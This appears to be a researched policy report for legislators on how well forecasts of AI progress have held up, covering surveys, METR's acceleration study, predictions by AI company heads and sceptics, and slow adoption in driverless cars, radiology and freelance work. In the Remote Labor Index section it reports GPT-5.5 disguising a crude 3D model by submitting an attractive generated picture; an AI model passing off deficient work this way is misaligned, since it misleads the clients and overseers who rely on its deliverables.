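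The panel's forecast for 2027 may still prove right, however, because the question requires the Clay institute to accept the solution. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, and the only earlier award took more than seven years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave just 2% for 2027 for this reason. If the institute has accepted no AI solution by the end of 2027, a forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though the capability arrived in 2026.

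The waiting period may also explain some of the low figures for 2030, so those figures don't show exactly how badly the experts misjudged the mathematics. But it can't explain the 40% chance they gave to no recognised solution by 2040. Their written reasons are more informative. Experts who gave low probabilities often said that the problems needed deep new concepts, which language models could not supply, or that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Experts who gave high probabilities pointed to rising scores on mathematics tests and to a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to a solution. DeepMind was not the first to reach one, but those experts had judged the field correctly.

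### What forecasters got wrong, and why

Across all these exercises, forecasters were mostly too slow about what AI software can do, and too fast about physical machines and public attention.

| Result | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Too slow | Competition and research mathematics; hard programming problems; computer-security tasks; help with weapons; AI companies' revenue |
| About right | The number of 2016 tasks that AI could do by 2023; machine-learning engineering in 2025; FrontierMath in 2025 (AI Digest respondents) |
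| Too fast | Games and robots in the 2016 survey; software repair in 2025; public concern in 2025; hydrogen and carbon capture |

Many forecasters failed to extrapolate from past trends. Epoch AI read the reasons that AI Digest's respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that some said only that the test looked hard, without mentioning how fast scores had been rising. Others assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. The success of the trend-following algorithm in the 2022 tournament also suggests that forecasters neglected trends, but this evidence is weak because many of the tournament's 38 questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which such an algorithm predicts well.

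Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose which one. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the slower trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. He also misread how test scores rise. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may double again, so a low score can become a high one within a few model releases.

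An outdated baseline caused part of the error in the revenue forecast. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI was months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. The forecast for METR's test had a related problem. When the panel was forecasting, the best public result was about to double because the company had a stronger model that METR had not yet added.

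General caution is a less convincing explanation. If forecasters disliked predicting change, they would have underestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture too. AI Digest's respondents were not cautious people, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. Superforecasters do tend to start from how often something has happened before, which works well for wars and elections but badly for a technology that gets several times better each year, as AI does.

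The difference between software and physical machines fits the results better. A company can improve a model and sell it to millions of customers within months, while a hydrogen plant takes years to build. But solar panels are physical too, and forecasters badly underestimated them, so the distinction is at best a rough guide.

### Whether short timelines go with accuracy

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those with later dates. They were no more accurate, even though most forecasters had underestimated progress on these questions. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, the comparison provides almost no evidence about people who expect it in 2080.

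Comparing the two groups gives short timelines more support. AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd, who joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. By September 2026 the score was 94%. AI Digest's respondents, who expected human-level AI around 2030, therefore forecast this test much better than the panel, which puts AGI around 2050. However, this is only one test, and AI Digest's respondents were forecasting just a year ahead.

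Success on such tests does not establish when AGI will arrive either. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because only one of them thinks the tests resemble real work. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, however much they know about AI.

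The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. The accuracy scores combined AI questions with climate and nuclear ones, so a score for AI alone might have shown something different. A legislator can use these records to decide whom to ask about AI over the next year, but the records give little help in choosing between an expert who says 2030 and one who says 2050. The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030 and will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

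## Checking the record of those who promote short timelines

A committee is more likely to hear a date from one well-known person than from a survey of thousands. That person's admirers and critics will remember different predictions, so a fair check covers the same points for everyone: the exact claim, when it was made, its deadline, and the outcome.

Well-known predictions tend to be bolder than the answers people give in surveys. jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, graded 11 predictions about 2025. Eight overestimated progress. Only one was fully correct, and it came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype. The groups in surveys and tournaments mostly expected too little. jessicata suggests they differ because people who make striking predictions about the next year are usually the ones who expect the most from it.

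### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast for 2022 to 2026. He foresaw training runs that cost over $100 million, models that do better when they reason in steps, American limits on chip exports, and AI assistants becoming truly useful in 2026.

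He predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiating game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to have split the internet into rival territories by now, which was much too early. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, but few five-year forecasts of any technology have been this accurate.

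His median date for AGI has moved in both directions, according to the history of his forecasts that the group publishes:

| When he made the forecast | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the last of these changes. Measurements suggested that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling every four months, where Kokotajlo had previously assumed five and a half. He had also thought that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This was a more subjective reason, since another forecaster could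 have seen the same model and left the figure at three years.

The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, has done moderately well. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. It raised that estimate to about 75% in July, after a preliminary check with newer data. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that advance would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

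The grading also revealed an error in the group's published graph of how the length of AI's coding tasks would grow. Actual growth was 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the one on the graph. The fairer grade is 0.66, because readers saw the graph.

In February the group also thought AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. In November it concluded the reverse. Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic, which put that part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

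If 1.7 is right, a 4% forecast earns a Brier score of about 0.92, close to the worst possible. The people whom critics most often accuse of exaggerating had been far too cautious about the quantity they cared about most. They volunteered this and said they could not yet confidently explain why the model had failed.

All the group's forecasters have now moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. In August, the earliest median in the group was Kokotajlo's, at the end of 2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027. They wrote the update in a hurry and asked readers to report errors.

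### The study behind the new dates

The biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

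The published estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, climbed this index before and after October 2025. Since then, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

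METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the 1.7 that surprised the AI Futures Project. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had helped in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

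Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, including those of estimates of algorithmic progress. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

Two details bear on METR's independence. During this period, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers have to trust METR for much of the estimate, though neither detail suggests that the estimate is wrong.

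### The sceptics' replies

Cotra argues that METR's figure implies a surprisingly large speed-up in research labour. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Training compute did not grow any faster, so if the overall pace of progress doubled, algorithms must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas, which takes labour, and by running experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to around ten times.

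A tenfold speedup means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model had sped up their own work, and the October result was 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning but later changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, even a sevenfold speed-up in labour is worth as much as having about 11 times the compute. This implies that Anthropic should rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best AI models. A similar calculation implies that it should also rather lose 98% of its researchers than those models. Tadepalli doubts that anyone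 at the company would agree.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In Tadepalli's model, that implies labour about 1.3 times as fast. This is probably too low for our purposes, because the survey leaves out any help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and OpenAI may be getting less from its models than Anthropic is from its own. But a considered trade-off is better evidence than an emoji, and 1.3 is far below 12.

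Tadepalli's other main argument is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its past trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He has no figures for how much experiment compute Anthropic bought, and relies instead on the sensible inference that a company would give more compute to researchers who had become more productive.

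The forecast depends on what caused the speed-up, even though the pace so far is the same either way. AI that improves its own software could make progress faster and faster within months, while new computing power has to be bought, delivered and installed.

Another critic, who posts as dprkay, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the points also fit a single jump, when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump is weaker evidence about next year's progress than a steady acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the jump alone was a defensible reading when people could see only public models, but that evidence from Anthropic's internal models has ruled it out. dprkay agrees that progress accelerated somewhat, so the two disagree mainly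 about how much.

Even full automation of AI research might not lead quickly to AI that is better at everything. Tadepalli points out that METR did not address this step, which is where people with long timelines expect the delay. An automated researcher might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that takes years to collect. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, also separates the two questions. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he revised his views strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards a runaway "intelligence explosion" afterwards.

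The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is much weaker. A forecast of 2027 depends on both claims being true and on the acceleration continuing, so it deserves less confidence than METR's headline figure.

### The heads of AI companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one of the most quoted AI predictions in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He didn't say whose code, and readers on LessWrong have argued over whether he meant lines of code everywhere, useful code, or code at his own company.

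The prediction failed on any of these readings. Anthropic is about the most favourable test case, since its engineers have early access to its best models. Yet according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products. The 90% mark Amodei predicted was therefore at least nine months overdue, and his prediction of "essentially all" had also failed, though he was right about where programming was going.

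Reaching 90% would also have raised productivity less than the figure suggests. A researcher at Redwood Research guessed that engineers at that level would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as many lines of code, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

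Amodei did better in August 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a generally well-educated person. That was true well before August 2026. His larger prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 remains open.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has repeatedly predicted when AI will become smarter than people. In July 2020 he thought it was less than five years away. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he expected superintelligence that year or "next year for sure". At Davos in January 2026, he said AI could be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. Since 2024 his predicted date has stayed one or two years away, and his promised dates for driverless cars have slipped in much the same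 way.

Sam Altman's dated claims have done better, partly because they are more modest. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Few people who have followed mathematics this year would dispute that such systems have arrived.

In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail completely. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It had never set a test for an "intern", and it judged the result itself. In a follow-up report in November, it estimated that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A human intern with that record would be useful but need plenty of supervision, so the claim is fair if "intern"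 is taken literally.

| Who | Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An hour's talk with AI could be like talking to an educated person | August 2023 | August 2026 | Came true |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Musk | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2020 | July 2025 | Missed |
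| Musk | AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | Superintelligence "for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |
| Altman | AI that produces new insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Came true |
| Altman | Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Altman | AGI, probably | 2025 | January 2029 | Open |

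### Aschenbrenner, Cotra and the State of AI Report

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He gave no probability, and the deadline is still a year away, but the claim looks much stronger now than when he made it.

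Some of his near-term predictions can now be checked. He expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and on OpenAI's test of office tasks, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals about 83% of the time. He also noted that if AI revenue kept doubling every six months, one large technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in July, but neither did alone. He was too early on revenue, but much closer than the panels that underestimated it.

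Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, revised her forecast to an earlier date. In 2020, at Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model to do what a human brain does, and when somebody could afford it. This method, known as "biological anchors", gave a median of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. Many readers at the time found that date alarmingly early. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

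Her main mistake seems to have been about algorithms, and a small change in one assumption can move this kind of forecast by decades. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

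In November 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared their median estimates of how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people do remotely. Kokotajlo said four, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. The question is still open, but all the large surprises since then have favoured the shorter estimates, and Cotra now thinks that what she calls a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year.

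The State of AI Report is a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, who makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and publicly grades the previous year's. Roughly half come true. In October 2024 he correctly predicted that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and that a conference or workshop would accept a paper written by AI. He wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off. A year later he predicted that local opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections, which fits what voters told exit pollsters. His predictions carry no probabilities either, and many are about business rather than capability, but because he grades the whole list every year, he can't report only the predictions that came true.

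### People who predicted slow progress

Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks, which range from understanding a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery, come from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that runs to the end of 2027. His best-known claim, in the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, is harder to grade because it gave no threshold or date. He was wrong if he meant that such systems would soon stop improving, but right for at least several years if he meant that they would stay unreliable.

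In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, even if it was a "GPT-5000". Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He added that he might be wrong, and he was. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on five of six of his exams by January 2029. He had won every public bet of his that had come due by then. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of the exams, and GPT-4 got an A on it that March.

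François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, suggested that the AI investment bubble would burst in 2026. It has not burst, with less than a month of the year left.

Even people who worry about fast AI progress have underestimated it. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described it as very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

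Sceptics have a good record when predicting that a particular breakthrough would not arrive within the year, but a poor one when claiming that AI could never do something or had stopped improving. The first kind of prediction is easy to get right because most bold claims about the next year fail. Someone who always rejects those claims will usually be right, but will be wrong in the year a major breakthrough does arrive, when an accurate prediction matters most.

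### Money and changes of mind

If financial interest explained these errors, people with money in AI would predict dates that are too early and everyone else would be roughly right. Musk and Amodei fit the first half. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake because he now runs an investment fund that does well if AI grows as he predicted.

Much of the record doesn't fit the idea that people's predictions follow their financial interests. Gates owned a great deal of Microsoft stock when he said that the technology behind Microsoft's most important partnership had levelled off. Cotra had no AI product to sell, and her forecast was probably too late by a decade or more. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and his forecasts have been both too early and too late. LeCun, a sceptic, now gains if language models disappoint because he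 has founded a company that is developing an alternative, but he made his failed prediction years before founding it.

Anthropic has even erred towards caution. METR reviewed the company's public risk report from August and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An AI company has reasons to look fast to investors but slow to regulators, and its own safety policy attaches consequences to going too fast. Knowing only that a speaker has money at stake therefore doesn't tell a legislator whether the predicted date is more likely to be too early or too late.

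People with money at stake also tend to know more. Mowshowitz complains that insiders warned for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, yet outsiders acted surprised when METR confirmed it. The sensible response to a chief executive's predicted date is to give it less weight and ask for the underlying data, which someone independent can then check.

A forecaster's revisions can show whether they are taking account of everything they know, which a single date can't. Forecasters who do so should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should have made it already. Someone whose predicted date moves a year later every year fails this test, and Musk has come close to that since 2024. Kokotajlo passes it, since his median moved later through 2025 and earlier in 2026, and he published his reasons each time.

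A forecaster can pass the test and still be inaccurate. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by more than two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026, then earlier by a year and a half in the next three months. Swings that large suggest either that the evidence is changing quickly or that he gives too much weight to the latest evidence. The under-4% forecast also suggests that the group's models were overconfident. Tadepalli suspects, too, that people revise more readily towards early dates than towards late ones. The AI Futures Project is partly an exception, because it moved its dates later when progress in 2025 fell short of its expectations.

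The group publishes its old median forecasts beside its new ones, which is more useful to a legislator than any single date. Anyone can look up Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast and see that he then expected AGI about as late as the experts who now put it around 2050. Nobody at xAI keeps a similar record of Musk's predictions, so his critics have to compile one.

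## Separating the date AI can do a task from the date it is widely used

A forecaster can correctly predict the year AI will be able to do a job and still be wrong by ten years about when it will change how people work. Before that change happens, someone has to turn that ability into a product, and other people have to buy it, trust it and rearrange their work around it.

Suppose an AI system passes a national accounting exam next spring. A furniture company that handles 2,000 invoices a month tries the system, which gets 99% of them right. Someone still has to check every invoice, because nobody knows which 20 are wrong. The company has to add the checker's wages to the price of the software when comparing it with a bookkeeper's salary. It keeps its records in three old programs and a filing cabinet, so it must also pay someone to connect them. If the system gets the tax wrong, the tax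 office will fine the company, whose lawyer will want to know whether the software firm has to pay. The law may require a qualified person to sign the accounts. The owner has also worked with the same bookkeeper for 15 years and sees no reason to change.

The obstacles to wide use are reliability, cost, integration, liability, regulation and habit. Better AI removes some of them faster than others. A system that makes one mistake in 100,000 hardly needs a person to check its work, and one that can operate old programs by itself is cheaper to install, but neither improvement changes the rules on who must sign a company's accounts.

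### Driverless cars

In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone around Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. A 2012 prediction that a car would carry a passenger on public roads without a driver by 2015 would have been correct, but the heads of car and technology companies promised much more.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
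| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel, for ride services, in 2021 | Ford gave up on the plan in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough new cars within a few years for about a million trips a day | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 |
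| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

Waymo missed even a deadline two months away. In November 2018, Axios' *Breaking the logjam in Congress over self-driving cars* reported that the company planned to launch the first fully automated robotaxi service in Phoenix before the end of the year. Waymo opened a service that December, but with employees in the driver's seat.

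Mahan's car had to manage only one chosen route, while a taxi service has to handle roadworks, fire engines and anything else it meets over millions of trips. Waymo is still working on that, and it stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses California data for July to September, when remote staff had to help cars 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides. The cars also drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, which makes each paid trip more expensive.

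The service is nevertheless growing quickly. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, and its collision rate fell to the lowest in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable figures. By September it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that its ten largest local fleets have more than 3,600 cars in total (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A legislator who dismissed driverless cars as hype in 2021 would have been badly prepared for the next five years, despite being right about every promise in the table.

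Congress tried to legislate on driverless cars early. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have given the federal road safety agency new powers and overridden some state rules, at a time when nearly half the states had passed their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017). A Senate committee approved a similar bill a month later. That bill never reached the floor after some senators objected to overriding state law and to exempting large numbers of vehicles from safety standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*.

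The federal government was still working on rules for self-driving cars in the summer of 2026. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes an effort to write safety requirements for how the cars behave on the road. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on how the cars should respond to emergency crews, after Waymo cars had delayed some. Neither problem was visible in 2017, when hardly any self-driving cars shared the road with emergency vehicles.

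Local politicians help decide where driverless taxis may operate. Waymo carries passengers in Nashville and Orlando, but on 12 November a committee of the Washington, D.C. council voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis there (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Council members and activists had argued about lost jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Driverless trucks face similar resistance, including lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). When a city gets driverless taxis therefore depends partly on the votes of people whose jobs the cars threaten.

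### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists, though he added that it might take ten.

Some early results supported him. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University built a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a small panel of radiologists. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 900 AI products for radiology. But most of these products look for only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything wrong. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025, reported that a program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that did not supply its training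 data.

Demand for radiologists rose. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Mousa, and average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists by then, 55% more than in 2016, *The New York Times* reported. The clinic was also using more than 250 AI models, many of them in radiology.

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Hospitals also need a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis. If radiologists can read scans faster, other doctors may order more of them.

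AI has still changed radiologists' work. About 48% of the radiologists in a 2024 European survey used it, up from 20% in 2018. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% without missing more cancers. Hinton told the *Times* in 2025 that his prediction had been only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

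That is a fair defence of his forecast but not of his advice. A country should train fewer radiologists when hospitals are about to need fewer. That will happen later than the date a program beats a panel at spotting pneumonia, and it may never happen. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school. If American programmes had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals would now be several thousand radiologists short.

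### The Remote Labor Index

Most AI products can spread faster than a robotaxi or a medical device, since nobody needs a permit to try a chatbot. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how much ordinary computer work AI can do. The researchers bought 240 finished projects, including product animations, floor plans, music and data charts, mostly from people who had done them for clients on a freelance website. A typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, although a few large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

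AI agents receive the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare the result with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as equal to or better than the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% (one video ran eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested) and damaged files in 18%.

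Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Some of the early rise came from fairer testing. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Later agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. Testing conditions are less likely to explain the latest jump, because the previous model, Fable 5.1, scored only 17.9% in Anthropic's table.

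The index also shows how reliability affects cost. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget gives a cost of at most $363, less than the freelancer average. But the client also has to find out which 41% of the work is acceptable, which can be difficult. GPT-5.5 once disguised a crude 3D model of a bathroom by submitting an attractive picture from an image generator, and a client would have had to open the model to notice. The testers also tried using an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high.

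A score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace everyone who works remotely. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect people in such jobs to delegate work to high-scoring AI and check the results, as programmers already do, because the test projects come with clear instructions and all the necessary files.

### Adoption, revenue and productivity

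About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Using AI can also raise activity much more than output. Demirer and colleagues found a 180% rise in coding activity but only a 30% rise in releases.

The revenue of AI companies, however, suggests that customers are using the tools, because they would not keep paying so much for tools they didn't use. Forecasters underestimated this revenue by almost half in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in July 2026.

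These figures are compatible because the Census Bureau counts how many firms use AI, not how much each one uses it. A bank that spends millions a month on AI agents counts once, and so does a florist who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement. Revenue can therefore grow very fast while most firms do little or nothing with AI. AI revenue is also still small relative to the economy. Even if all $100 billion came from American customers, it would equal about a third of 1% of US GDP. Revenue also measures what buyers pay, partly in the hope of future gains, and the benefit they get may be larger or smaller than that.

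The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

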